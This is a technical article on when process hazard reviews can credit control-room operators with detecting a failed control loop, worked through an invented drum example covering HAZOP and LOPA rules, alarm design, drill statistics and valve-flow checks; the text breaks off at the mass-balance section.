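# Operator detection of controller malfunction as a credited safeguard in process hazard reviews

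## What does a hazard review rely on when it expects operators to notice a failed control loop?

In a process hazard review, a team of engineers and operators systematically works through the drawings of a chemical plant, refinery or similar site. At each point they ask what could go wrong and how badly it could end, then list the safeguards that could prevent the harm. These include relief valves, automatic shutdowns and people. For a failed level controller, the team may write that the operator in the control room will see the level rising and step in. This assumes that the failure leaves a visible sign, that somebody sees the sign and reads it correctly, and that enough time remains to act.

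### The loop, the console and the safety system

A control loop uses a sensor, a controller and a final element, usually a valve, to hold a process variable at a wanted value, the set point. In a level loop, a transmitter measures the liquid in a vessel, the controller compares the reading with the set point, and a valve on the outlet opens or closes to correct the difference. Large plants run many such loops in one computer system, the basic process control system (BPCS). The *CCPS Process Safety Glossary*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety, defines the BPCS as the system that takes signals from the process, other programmable systems and operators, and generates outputs that keep the equipment working "within normal production limits". The usual hardware is a distributed control system (DCS).

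Operators supervise the BPCS from a console that shows plant diagrams, current values, trends over the past hours, the valve opening each controller commands, and a list of alarms. An operator can change a set point, or switch a loop to manual and move the valve directly. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, distinguishes alarms from trips. An alarm alerts a person to a departure from normal limits that requires timely action, which the person must then take. A trip detects an excursion beyond a setting tied to the plant's safe limits and automatically brings the equipment to a safe state.

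Trips belong to the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and final elements. AIChE defines this system as "separate and independent". The separation should keep the trips working when a fault disables a control loop. *Basic Process Control System*, a glossary entry from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), defines a BPCS as performing no safety function for which the plant claims a safety integrity level (a reliability grade from 1 to 4) of 1 or more.

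The operator usually relies on the basic process control system (BPCS) to notice a failed control loop. The readings, the trends and often the alarms reach the console through the same computers that run the loop, and sometimes come from the same transmitter the loop uses.

### A drum with a stuck valve

The running example is an invented drum, with round dimensions to keep the arithmetic easy. The drum is 4 m high, has a cross-section of 20 m² and contains a flammable liquid. Liquid flows in at 60 m³ an hour, and a level control loop holds the level at 2 m by adjusting the outlet valve. A high-level alarm sounds at 3.2 m, and the drum overflows at 4 m.

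If the outlet valve fails shut, the inflow of 60 m³ an hour, or 1 m³ a minute, raises the level by 0.05 m a minute over an area of 20 m². The level takes 24 minutes to rise the 1.2 m from the set point to the alarm, and another 16 minutes to rise the last 0.8 m to the rim. If nobody intervenes, overflow begins 40 minutes after the failure.

Engineers call this interval the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* uses the definition from the international functional-safety standard IEC 61508, which is the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event, assuming the safety function does not act. The drum's process safety time is long compared with many plant upsets, but the operator may get only part of it. An operator who happens to have the drum's trend on the screen can see it rising in a straight line within a few minutes of the failure. An operator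 who is busy with another unit learns of the failure from the alarm, 24 minutes into the 40, and has 16 minutes left to work out what has happened and stop the feed.

### One row of a HAZOP

The most common form of hazard review in these industries is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. DOE (2004), a handbook from the US Department of Energy, describes the procedure. The team divides the plant into sections, or nodes, and states the design intent of each. It then combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with parameters such as flow, pressure and level to identify deviations. For example, "more" with "level" gives "high level". For each deviation, the team agrees on the possible causes, the consequences, and the safeguards that keep the causes from leading to the consequences. If the safeguards look inadequate for the potential harm, the team recommends a change.

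For the drum, a team might write this row:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| High level in drum | Level loop fails; outlet valve shut | Drum overflows after 40 minutes; flammable liquid spills and may ignite | Level indication and high-level alarm at 3.2 m; operator notices and stops the feed |

The consequence column describes an overflow even though the drum has an alarm, because a rule in the DOE handbook requires the team to state the consequence as if the active protection had failed. Otherwise, every well-protected hazard would look harmless in the review.

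Published examples treat the same situation with more caution. The *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) of the NSW Department of Planning, in Australia, contain a worked study of a fictitious distillation unit. One row concerns a product receiver, a vessel much like the drum, which overfills when its pump, level controller or valve fails. The row lists no safeguards. The team recommends a high-level alarm independent of the level controller, and asks for further study of whether the alarm should call the operator or shut off the furnace gas automatically. The team also recommends an alarm for low level in the column, which causes no harm, but notes that this alarm need not be independent of the controller. In a sample row from AIChE's *LOPC Survey* (2023), on loss of containment, the safeguards against a pressure regulator failing open are a vent to the flare that opens automatically and, as backup,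 a relief valve sized for that failure, neither of which relies on a person.

The drum's safeguard cell has another weakness. The indication, alarm and operator it lists form a single chain, though on a quick reading they could be mistaken for three barriers. The operator has no reason to act without the indication or the alarm, and neither of those protects anything until the operator acts.

There is also a dispute about what belongs in that cell. Hazard reviewers generally count equipment or a person's action as a safeguard if it would probably stop an initiating cause from developing into an accident, or would limit the damage. The definition comes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety and is quoted by Lay, Long and colleagues (2012) in *Are Your Credits Worthy?* Lay and colleagues, staff of the US workplace safety agency OSHA, complain that review teams often list controls, which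 keep the process inside its normal range, instead of safeguards, which work once a control has failed. They count the BPCS, normal operating procedures, routine training and the instruments that operators use to handle everyday variation as controls. Redundant instruments with a separate, independent alarm could be a safeguard, and so could an emergency procedure if the review team has checked that operators know it and can carry it out.

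By that standard, "level indication" does not belong in the drum's row, since the operator uses the same reading during normal operation. The alarm may stay if it has its own transmitter. "Operator notices" is harder to classify because operators watch trends as part of normal operation, but doing so is most useful after a control has failed, which is when the definition of a safeguard applies.

### From a listed safeguard to a credited layer

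A HAZOP usually records safeguards in words. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) quantifies the more serious scenarios. The analyst estimates how often the initiating cause occurs and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each protection layer fails when the plant needs it. This probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 1 for a layer that never works, and 0.1 for a layer that fails one time in ten and so cuts the risk tenfold. The calculation can also include other factors, such as the chance that a spill ignites or that somebody is nearby. Analysts deliberately use coarse values, usually whole powers of ten.

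Applied to the drum, the calculation is short. HSE accepts no claimed failure rate better than 10⁻⁵ an hour for a control system without safety status, which comes to about one failure in eleven years, or roughly 0.1 a year. HSE's typical figure for an operator failing to take the correct action on demand, in a well-designed system, is 0.1. Then:

frequency of overflow = 0.1 per year × 0.1 = 0.01 per year

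If the control loop fails once in ten years and the operator's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.1, an overflow is expected once in a hundred years. An independent high-level trip with a PFD of 0.01 reduces that to once in ten thousand years. But if the operator's PFD is really 1, because the console would show no sign of the failure, an overflow is expected once in ten years without the trip and once in a thousand with it. The review has then credited the operator with a tenfold reduction that doesn't exist, and the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

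LOPA therefore credits only independent protection layers (IPLs). AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, an entry in the same glossary, describes an IPL as a device, system or action that can stop the scenario and is unaffected by the initiating event or the action of any other layer. It also lists seven attributes that the plant must design and manage for: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, regular validation and audit, access security, and management of change.

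*Practical Experience of Retrospective HAZOP and LOPA studies for an Offshore Platform* (Ellis, 2016) is a rare account from practice, in which a consultant describes several years of reviews at a large oil field complex. The LOPA teams took the safeguards listed in the HAZOP and asked whether each one prevented the specific event, was fully independent of the cause and of the other layers, and could be given a reliability figure, which generally required registration and regular testing. Many safeguards failed, "particularly alarms on the DCS", because they shared equipment with the controls or because nobody managed them as safety-related alarms. Others failed because they relied on a response from the same operator who had started the event. Ellis warns that a long list of safeguards can create a false sense of security after a HAZOP.

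On the one platform for which Ellis gives figures, the teams credited 57 IPLs, of which 58% were safety instrumented functions, 40% pressure relief and 2% mechanical interlocks. None was an alarm or an operator response, though Ellis adds that this platform may not represent the others. An alarm with a trained response can still qualify, since HSE's figure of 0.1 would otherwise be pointless. But the absence of any on this platform means that an entry such as "operator notices" is only a candidate for credit, to be tested against rules on independence, time and training.

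Whether a safeguard counts as an independent protection layer can also depend on the cause of the failure. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, points out that the same safeguard may qualify in one scenario and not in another. The drum's alarm works when the outlet valve sticks. But if the level transmitter freezes at 2 m and the alarm takes its signal from that transmitter, the drum can fill to the rim while the console shows a steady, normal level.

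### PID, model predictive and learned controllers

So far the controller has been a conventional one, and most are. Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control*, name two methods as arguably the most popular in the chemical industry. The simpler is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which computes its output from the error *e*, the gap between the measurement and the set point:

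output = K₁ × *e* + K₂ × (sum of *e* over time) + K₃ × (rate of change of *e*)

An engineer picks the three constants of a PID controller. With K₁ at 50 percentage points of valve opening per metre, a drum level 0.2 m too high makes the controller open the outlet valve by 10 more points. PID control doesn't guarantee the best possible performance, but as long as the level stays above the set point, the summed error grows and the demand on the outlet valve keeps rising.

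At each step, model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the process to predict how the level, flows and other variables will change over a coming time window. It then searches for the sequence of valve moves that best meets a stated objective within stated limits, such as a maximum level of 3 m. Its moves can surprise an operator because it may act on a disturbance before it shows in the level. But the model, objective and limits are written down, so an engineer can check them.

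A learned controller gets its mapping from measurements to outputs by fitting it to data or by trial in a simulator. Reinforcement learning is the main example of learning by trial. At each moment the process is in some state *s*, the controller takes an action *a*, and it receives a reward *R*. Training adjusts the controller's rule of behaviour, its policy, to maximise the expected sum of future rewards:

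E[ *R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Devarakonda and colleagues note that the reward can reflect cost, deviation from the set point, safety or other aims. In modern versions, the policy is commonly a neural network with many fitted weights.

An operator may learn less from the output of a neural network trained by reinforcement learning than from the output of a PID controller. Unless its designers build it in, the network is not guaranteed to open the valve wider as the level rises. If the reward combines level with energy cost, the controller may let the level drift because drifting carried little penalty in the simulator. The review of reinforcement learning also lists generalisation to unfamiliar conditions, uncertainty and limited observability as unsolved problems, and it describes ways to build safety constraints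 into training. Some designs avoid part of the problem by using reinforcement learning only to tune the constants of a PID controller, which keeps the familiar structure.

The Japanese refiner ENEOS runs a learned controller on a working plant. According to DOE, most HAZOP studies identify causes at the level of components, such as a control valve that fails open, but a learned controller can produce a bad output while every component works as built. The NSW Department of Planning observed that even ordinary programmable systems have failure modes that differ from those in a conventional HAZOP. It recommended considering a separate computer HAZOP, which also lets the team examine how the operator and computer interact.

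If a learned controller replaced the drum's level controller, it could settle on the wrong valve opening even though the outlet valve works and the transmitter reads correctly. The level would creep up over several hours to 3 m, still below the alarm, and the trend would look like any slow change in plant load. A HAZOP team could leave the old row unchanged, with "operator notices" in the last column and a PFD of 0.1 in the LOPA that follows. Does that credit still hold when the controller's errors stay within normal ranges and produce plausible trends? If not, what would the plant have to add before a review team could defend it?

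## What rules must operator response meet to be credited as a protection layer?

To be credited in LOPA, the drum's safeguard "operator notices and stops the feed" must meet requirements from three main sources. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) set out criteria for human protection layers in a 2001 book on LOPA and in 2015 guidelines. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, limits the credit that an ordinary control system can receive. HSE tells its inspectors what to expect through operational guidance, including OG 47, which covers alarms that need an operator's response.

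Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* (OG 47), an alarm function credited as protection against a major accident must include the sensors, the annunciator, the operator's response, and the output elements that the operator works directly or through the console. *Functional Safety and Alarm Management* (2024), a slide set from the 61508 Association, an industry group, likewise places the alarm equipment, the response equipment and the operator's activity inside the safety system.

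The layer's probability of failure depends on every part of the chain. If the drum's operator fails one time in ten, and the transmitter and the feed valve each fail one time in fifty, the whole layer fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.14, so it no longer provides a tenfold reduction.

### Independence from the cause

The CCPS criteria begin with independence from the cause and from the other layers, according to *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, by process safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026). The paper's list of criteria follows the 2015 guidelines, but much of its method for validating a human layer comes from draft text that CCPS cut before publication, so the method carries less authority than the list.

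The test applies to every component a layer uses. Process Improvement Institute, a consulting firm, includes in a control loop the taps and thin impulse lines that connect the process to the transmitter, the transmitter, the input module, the logic solver, the output module and the valve. If the drum's outlet valve sticks, an operator who tries to open it from the console is using the failed part. Stopping the feed passes the test if the feed valve and its output card are separate from the level loop's.

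The criteria also rule out crediting an operator whose own error started the event, because the fatigue, distraction or faulty instruction behind the error may persist. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, exclude the operator's whole workgroup, including supervisors, unless enough time or distance separates the error from the response or an alarm repeats often enough to prompt a second attempt.

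In a storage example from the 2026 paper, an operator fails to switch away from a pressurised sphere that is running low. The review team gives no credit to the ordinary level indication and low-level alarm, because they are part of the cause. It lists as a possible layer a separate low-level alarm that takes its signal from the safety system's transmitter and leaves more than 60 minutes to switch. For this layer to be valid, the site must describe the response in a written guide and have each operator practise it once a year. The person who responds may well be the one who missed the first reading, so the credit depends on the separate alarm and the long time available.

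### Counting several functions in one control system

Most plants announce alarms through the BPCS, so a strict reading of independence would deny credit to most operator responses once a control loop has failed. IEC 61511 instead allows limited credit, according to a January 2025 podcast with Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and sits on the American committee for the standard. A BPCS layer earns a risk reduction of at most ten, so its PFD can't be lower than 0.1. The analyst may claim one BPCS layer if a BPCS failure starts the scenario, and two if the cause lies elsewhere.

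Marszal's example is a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. Two BPCS functions could help: a tube temperature alarm that prompts the operator to act, and an automatic cut to minimum firing. When a pump failure stops the flow, reviewers can credit both. When the flow control loop itself fails, they can credit only one, probably the alarm, because the automatic cut usually relies on the same flow sensor as the failed loop.

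Functions that share the BPCS must also be separate enough to support the claim. Marszal's rule of thumb is that they should have separate transmitters, input cards, output cards and valves, and share only the processor. A standby processor doesn't count as independent, because it takes over only after the system has detected a fault in the primary one.

*Guidelines for Counting Multiple Functions in One BPCS as IPLs*, from The Petro Solutions, compares two approaches to crediting more than one loop on the same logic solver, which practitioners call Approach A and Approach B. Approach A assumes that the failure of one loop invalidates every other loop on that logic solver. Approach B assumes that the fault is more likely to be in the sensor or valve than in the logic solver, and allows credit for another loop if evidence supports the logic solver's reliability. The usual evidence is a comparison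 of failure rates. According to *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure*, a conference abstract, the logic solver still works in 99 of 100 loop failures.

With that figure, the drum's alarm is worth nearly its full credit. In one loop failure out of a hundred, the processor has failed and the alarm fails with it. In the other 99, the operator's PFD is 0.1:

PFD = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109

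Under Approach A the PFD would be 1. Adding a second BPCS layer, also with a PFD of 0.1, would bring the combined PFD to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02. The shared processor makes this roughly double the 0.01 that simple multiplication gives, which is a reason to allow only one BPCS layer after a loop failure.

The 99-in-100 figure applies to sensors, valves and processors that break. A learned controller can compute a bad output on a healthy processor, and an alarm on the same processor would still work. The operator's response could then pass the independence test but earn no credit, because the bad output would not trigger the alarm.

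### A specific cue and a written response

*Final element failure alarms* (Kemble, 2022) concludes from IEC 62682, the international standard for alarm management, that an alarm is valid only if it has a defined response and there is enough time for the operator to complete it and for it to take effect. For alarms that a site designates as safety-related, HSE repeats EEMUA's stricter advice that the written response should be simple, obvious and invariant, and that the alarm should have the highest priority, look different from other alarms and stay in view for as long as it is active.

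An invariant response is the same whatever caused the alarm. If the drum's procedure tells the operator to stop the feed on a high-level alarm, the operator can do so without knowing whether the valve stuck, the controller malfunctioned or somebody mistyped a set point. If the operator must find the cause first, the credit depends on a diagnosis that may be difficult.

Bridges and colleagues want each credited response to have a troubleshooting guide, ideally one click away on the console. The guide gives the immediate action, then helps the operator decide whether the alarm is real, find and fix the cause, or bypass the problem. Its trigger is a stated minimum or maximum, set far enough inside the safe limits to leave time to act. Bridges and Clark assume that an operator will certainly skip a step, or get it substantially wrong, if the written procedure omits it.

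A safeguard recorded as "operator notices" has no trigger value and no written action. It could mean an operator who watches the drum's trend closely or one who glances at it twice a shift. When the learned controller lets the level creep up to 3 m, the alarm at 3.2 m does not sound, so nothing prompts the operator to use the troubleshooting guide.

### Enough time to act

The 2026 method divides the operator's task into three parts and compares their sum with the maximum allowable response time (MART):

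detection time + decision time + response time ≤ MART

Detection time runs from when the variable crosses its limit until a person notices. With a working alarm, it may be under a minute. If the plant relies on field rounds every four hours, detection time counts as at least four hours. If the plant relies on laboratory samples, detection time includes the interval between samples, transport, analysis and reporting.

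The method sets the decision time by type of situation because reviewers' own estimates varied widely. It allows 5 minutes when the cue is unambiguous, the control room is continuously staffed, and the process is simple and needs little or no diagnosis. It allows 10 minutes when the cue is unambiguous but the unit is complex and the operator has to work out the cause. Both values assume a decision aid such as a troubleshooting guide. The table lists novel faults as "Beyond LOPA" instead of giving a time, and the response to such a fault can't serve as a protection layer.

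The 10-minute figure comes from a 1983 handbook on human reliability in nuclear plants by Alan Swain and H. Guttmann. In the handbook, operators had a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis with at least 10 minutes available, and 99% with 40. Bridges and Clark note that these figures assume several operators in the control room, yearly practice, good working conditions and no other alarms. Many chemical plants have fewer people at the console. Even under the handbook's conditions, a 10-minute decision has a 10% chance of error, which alone equals a PFD of 0.1 and leaves no allowance for other failures.

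Response time covers the actions that follow the decision. At least two senior operators and a process engineer estimate it together.

The drum's high-level alarm leaves 16 minutes until overflow. If the operator takes 10 minutes to decide what to do, 6 minutes remain for everything else, including any delay in the alarm and the time the feed valve takes to close. The table lists invented but plausible detection and response times in minutes.

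| Drum response | Detection | Decision | Response | Total | Fits in 16? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit, feed valve closed from the console | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Complex unit, feed valve closed from the console | 1 | 10 | 2 | 13 | Yes |
| Complex unit, hand valve closed in the field | 1 | 10 | 7 | 18 | No |

Without an alarm, operator response fails the test for this drum. An operator who checks the level trend once an hour may take up to 60 minutes to see the level rising, but the drum overflows 40 minutes after the rise begins.

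The drum's 16 minutes would meet some other published rules but not all of them. Bridges and colleagues accept a PFD of 0.1 on expert judgement alone only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, one less than the drum allows. In 2011 Bridges and Clark described 20 minutes as the norm, although some organisations accepted 10 or even 5 when the whole response took place in the control room. exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a consultancy paper, reproduces a table by Marszal and a colleague that requires more than 20 minutes and otherwise sets the PFD at 1. It also mentions a company that gives no credit if the process safety time is under 10 minutes; the drum's is 40.

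The same alarm on the same drum is therefore credited with a tenfold reduction or none, depending on the rule. Moving the alarm from 3.2 m to 2.9 m would leave the operator 22 minutes, enough for credit for this failure whichever rule is applied, but it would also cause more alarms in normal operation.

### Training, validation and audit

Everyone who might have to respond needs training, on every shift, including those who cover for illness and holidays. IEC 62682 requires documented initial and refresher training for "highly managed alarms", a class that includes safety alarms. Kemble lists further duties, including periodic tests with recorded results, an audit trail when somebody suppresses an alarm, and a substitute alarm or procedure when an alarm is out of service for more than a shift.

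For alarm functions that claim a risk reduction of up to ten, OG 47 refers inspectors to HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low/undefined safety integrity*. That document calls for competent staff, an unambiguous specification of the function and periodic tests for hidden dangerous faults. Plants must also control changes, including access to software. Control and safety functions should be independent "wherever reasonably practicable", which is less strict than the CCPS rule.

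A site must then show that the response works as often as claimed. Bridges and colleagues argue that a procedure and a training programme are not enough to justify a failure probability of 0.1. They offer three ways to justify it: screening, calculation and drills.

The operator response passes the screen and keeps its PFD of 0.1 if the operator has at least 15 minutes, the response has explicit criteria or instructions, it does not involve several people, and the actions give feedback that they are working.

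The calculation starts from an error rate of 0.0008 and multiplies it by factors for time, stress, fatigue, procedures, displays and other conditions. A further factor depends on *N*, the number of times a year each operator practises the response or performs it for real:

practice factor = (250 / *N*)^0.6 + 0.4 × (*N* / 1000)²

With one practice a year, the factor is about 27, which gives a PFD of 0.022 if every other condition is good. But the method's table marks three less favourable conditions as normal for the process industry. Procedures no more than 75% accurate multiply the error rate by 20, slight fatigue doubles it, and the lack of a standard for verbal communication triples it when people have to coordinate the response. Inaccurate procedures and slight fatigue alone raise the PFD to about 0.88, and the method gives no credit above 0.1. The four-statement screen doesn't cover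 fatigue or the accuracy of procedures, so a plant with ordinary procedures could pass the screen and fail the calculation.

Bridges and colleagues prefer to validate operator response with drills. Bridges and Casarez (2020) state in *LOPA in Action* that drill data must show success in 90% of cases for a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, and in 99% for 0.01. An audit then checks the procedures, training and data, typically after one year and every five years after that.

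### The drill results

The 2026 paper repeats data that Bridges and Clark published in 2011 from chemical companies in the United States, Canada and Malaysia. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator an index card that described an alarm and gave the MART. The operator carried out the response while the supervisor timed it, and failed if the action was wrong or took too long. The tests covered 12 alarm responses, such as low flow of acid to a generator and high level in an ammonia absorber. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes.

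The table of results lists between 5 and 12 tests for each response. They add up to 98, and no operator failed.

No failures in 98 tests doesn't mean that the failure probability is zero. If the true probability were *p*, the chance of 98 successes in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁹⁸. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the approximate 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/98) ≈ 0.03

The drills are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling drill error rates to allow for the stress of a real event, which would raise that upper figure to about 6%, still below 0.1 (10%).

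The bound assumes that the tests were independent and that one failure probability applies to all operators, alarms and sites. Neither assumption is certain, since the same operators may have taken several tests. Taken alone, a response with no failures in 5 tests has an upper bound of 45%, and one with no failures in 10 tests has an upper bound of 26%. The bound falls below 10% only after 29 tests without a failure, so none of the 12 responses had enough tests to justify its credit alone. Pooling the responses is reasonable only if they are alike. The sites thought they were, because operators responded in the same way to different alarms.

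A more serious limit, which both papers state, is that the drills didn't test whether operators detect an alarm. The card told them which alarm had sounded. If operators fail to respond correctly in 6% of real events, a total PFD of 0.1 leaves only about 4% for every other failure, including a failed transmitter, an alarm missed among others and an operator who is looking elsewhere. The drills provide no information about controller errors that set off no alarm, because every test began with the operator knowing that something was wrong. Staff at the sites suggested adding stress and surprise to the drills, and using simulators to test detection and diagnosis.

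The time drills take is a weak excuse for skipping them. Bridges and Clark give the example of a unit with 20 operators and 130 credited responses, or 2,600 combinations. At 10 minutes each, testing every combination once a year takes about 22 hours per operator. If the responses are similar enough to form one group, a random sample of 131 tests reduces the time to about an hour per operator. Eight failures in that sample would invalidate the whole group, or four after allowing for stress.

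### From no credit to a hundredfold reduction

Companies differ widely in how they apply these rules. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) describes a survey of more than 200 safety practitioners around the world. Some companies gave alarms no credit in LOPA, while others allowed a risk reduction of up to 100.

Companies that give no credit doubt that they can measure human reliability. Bridges and Clark accept that measuring error rates at a site is difficult, and give this as one reason for refusing credit. The 2026 paper, which argues for human layers, attributes part of the reluctance to prejudice and distrust of review teams. It argues that instrumented systems fail too, and that a person can recognise a false alarm and prevent an unnecessary shutdown. This is a fair point for an alarm with a practised response, but it gives little support for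 crediting an operator who has to notice an unannounced fault.

Crediting operator response with a hundredfold risk reduction requires exceptional conditions. HSE considers a PFD of 0.01 the best achievable, and only where a site takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps them under review. The table in the exida paper lists 0.01 only for a small set of shutdowns that staff have practised until the response is automatic, and notes that most process plants rarely achieve this. Bridges and Clark associate 0.01 with more than 40 minutes of available time, a full human reliability analysis and alarm equipment built to a safety integrity level. Under OG 47, an alarm function credited with more than a tenfold reduction counts as a safety instrumented system and must meet all the design and testing requirements of IEC 61511. Stack and Delanoy's *Evaluating Human Response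 to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool developed at Dow Chemical that shows whether a single tenfold credit is viable, and treats a second as outside the tool's scope.

Calculated values give little reason to relax these conditions. Bridges and Clark estimate the response to high temperature in a tank of monomer, a reactive liquid that could run away and burst the tank. If the control-room operator has to call a colleague in the field to start the water spray, the PFD is 0.047, which supports a tenfold credit. If the operator can start the spray alone and check it on a video screen, the PFD is 0.005, which they consider enough for a hundredfold credit. The whole difference comes from changes in two judged factors, communication and feedback, and neither figure includes a correction for site conditions. Drills could test whether the hundredfold credit is justified, but it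 would take 299 without a failure to show a PFD below 0.01 with 95% confidence, about three times as many as the three companies ran in total.

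## How do operators notice that a conventional control loop has failed?

The drills at chemical companies began with a card that told the operator which alarm had sounded. On an ordinary shift, the operator learns of a failed loop from the console, a colleague in the field or a laboratory result. The valve can stick, the transmitter can freeze at one value or drift from the true one, and the controller's output can stop moving or run to the top or bottom of its range. Some of these failures raise an alarm within seconds, while others leave the console looking normal until the drum overflows.

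### Alarms on the measurement

An absolute alarm sounds when a measurement crosses a fixed value, such as 3.2 m for the drum level. It reveals any failure that pushes the measured level that far, but it can be slow. If the outlet valve fails shut, the alarm sounds after 24 minutes. If the valve sticks half open and the inflow later rises from 60 to 72 m³ an hour, the level climbs only 0.01 m a minute and the alarm takes two hours to sound.

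A deviation alarm compares the measurement with the set point. In an example from Rockwell Automation's product manual *Alarm types*, a temperature loop has a set point of 50 °C and limits of 3 °C either way, so the alarm sounds at 47 or 53 °C. On the drum, an alarm set at 0.3 m would sound 6 minutes after the valve failed shut. But a limit this tight suits few level loops. Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, estimate that about two-thirds of level controllers exist to absorb surges by letting the level move so that the flow downstream stays smooth. On such a drum, an alarm set at 0.3 m would sound in normal operation. A deviation alarm also follows the set point, so if somebody enters 3.1 m by mistake, the alarm soon clears as the level settles there.

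A rate-of-change alarm compares successive readings. The shut valve raises the drum's level by about 4 mm in five seconds, less than the ripple on many liquid surfaces, so the readings compared have to be several minutes apart.

The fastest alarm detects a fault in the signal itself. GE Vernova's manual *Alarm Types for the Analog Alarm Block* gives communication errors and out-of-range values a higher priority than level, rate or deviation alarms. Many transmitters send their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If the drum's transmitter covers 0 to 4 m, a level of 2 m gives 12 milliamps and a broken wire gives none, which the control system can flag within seconds. A transmitter that freezes at 12 milliamps or reads half a metre low still sends a valid signal, so it does not trigger this alarm.

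### The controller's output

The controller's output, which is the command it sends to the valve, often shows a failure before the level does. Desborough and Miller, who worked for the automation supplier Honeywell, report that plants commonly configure alarms for a high, low or frozen output and for a loop that is out of its normal mode.

When the drum's outlet valve fails shut, the level rises and the controller keeps increasing its output to open the valve. The output starts at 50% and rises by 50 percentage points per metre of error, so it reaches 90% when the level is 0.8 m too high. That takes 16 minutes, or less if the controller also acts on the summed error. An output alarm at 90% would therefore give the operator at least 24 minutes before overflow, compared with 16 minutes for the high-level alarm.

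A controller output can reach its limit because the valve has stuck, a line has blocked, or the inflow exceeds what the valve can pass, so an output at its limit doesn't by itself identify the fault. Some loops also sit at a limit by design, such as the loop on a bypass that the plant uses only during start-up.

A frozen output is harder to notice because a working controller also barely moves the valve while the process is steady. Operators can see the fault only when the measurement has moved and the output hasn't followed.

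Operators can sometimes detect a frozen transmitter from the controller output, but this can take too long. Suppose the drum's level reading sticks at 1.98 m, 0.02 m below the set point, and the controller's summed-error term moves the valve by 2.5 points a minute for each metre of error. The controller then closes the outlet valve by 0.05 points a minute for as long as the reading is stuck. With a steady inflow of 60 m³ an hour and a valve that passes 1.2 m³ an hour for each point of opening, the drum overflows after about 4 hours and 40 minutes, when the output is still around 36%, far from any limit.

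### Flat lines and jumps in the trend

A working level measurement usually wavers a little, so a perfectly flat line suggests a frozen transmitter, but filtering can produce a similar line on a healthy loop. In one of Desborough and Miller's examples, heavy filtering in the control system was an attempt to compensate for a poorly performing valve.

A sudden jump is easier to judge, because the drum's size limits how fast its level can change. If the reading climbs half a metre in a minute, a real rise would need 10 m³ of liquid, but the inflow delivers only 1 m³ in that time, so the measurement must be wrong.

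According to Nash (2020), in *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights*, a valve that sticks and slips produces a saw-tooth or square wave in the trend. The sharp edges show when the valve stem breaks free. An experienced reader can learn a lot from such patterns. At a refinery in Durban, an expert looked at ordinary operating data from seven problem loops while technicians tested the valves directly. All seven valves failed the usual 1% limit on sticking and dead band, but the repairs confirmed a valve problem in only three loops, the same three the expert had picked from the trends.

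Seven loops is a small sample, and the expert knew that each had a problem. Desborough and Miller also warn that valve faults are much harder to diagnose in level loops, because the vessel accumulates the difference between inflow and outflow, which blurs the pattern. An operator who glances at the drum's trend between other jobs has a harder task than the expert in Durban.

### Valve opening against measured flow

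Engineers can calculate how much liquid should pass through a valve at a given opening:

flow = Kᵥ × f(*x*) × √(ΔP / SG)

The valve coefficient Kᵥ is the flow of water, in m³/h, through the fully open valve at a pressure drop of 1 bar. The opening characteristic f(*x*) is the fraction of Kᵥ available at opening *x*. ΔP is the pressure drop across the valve in bar, and SG is the liquid's specific gravity, its density relative to water.

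Suppose the drum's outlet valve has a coefficient of 80 and a linear characteristic, so that half the opening gives half the capacity. With a pressure drop of 1.8 bar and a specific gravity of 0.8, the expected flow at 50% is:

80 × 0.5 × √(1.8 / 0.8) = 60 m³ an hour

The operator or a calculation in the control system compares the expected flow with the reading from a flow meter on the outlet line. If the valve fails shut while the controller commands 50%, the expected flow is 60 and the measured flow is zero. The difference appears as soon as the meter updates, more than 20 minutes before the high-level alarm.

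A valve stuck at 50% produces no gap between expected and measured flow until the controller output changes. If the inflow rises to 72 m³ an hour, the level is 0.3 m too high after half an hour and the output has risen to 65%. The expected flow at that output is 78 m³ an hour, but the measured flow is still 60. An alarm set to a difference of 10 m³ an hour would sound after about 17 minutes. The limit can't be much tighter, because pressure, density and wear also affect the flow.

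The expected flow also depends on the valve's characteristic. For an equal-percentage valve, a common type whose capacity grows by the same proportion with each equal step in opening, f(0.5) is typically about 0.14. The expected flow would then be 17 m³ an hour, and an engineer who used the linear formula would see a large mismatch on a healthy valve. A real mismatch has several possible causes, including a faulty flow meter and a closed hand valve downstream.

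The comparison tests only whether the valve carried out the controller's command. A drum with 72 m³ an hour coming in needs its outlet 60% open. If a frozen level reading leads the controller to command 50%, the outlet passes the 60 m³ an hour that the equation predicts, so the check does not detect the error. It would also miss a wrong opening chosen by a learned controller.

### The drum's mass balance

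A second calculation tests the level reading against the flows. Liquid that enters the drum and doesn't leave must raise the level:

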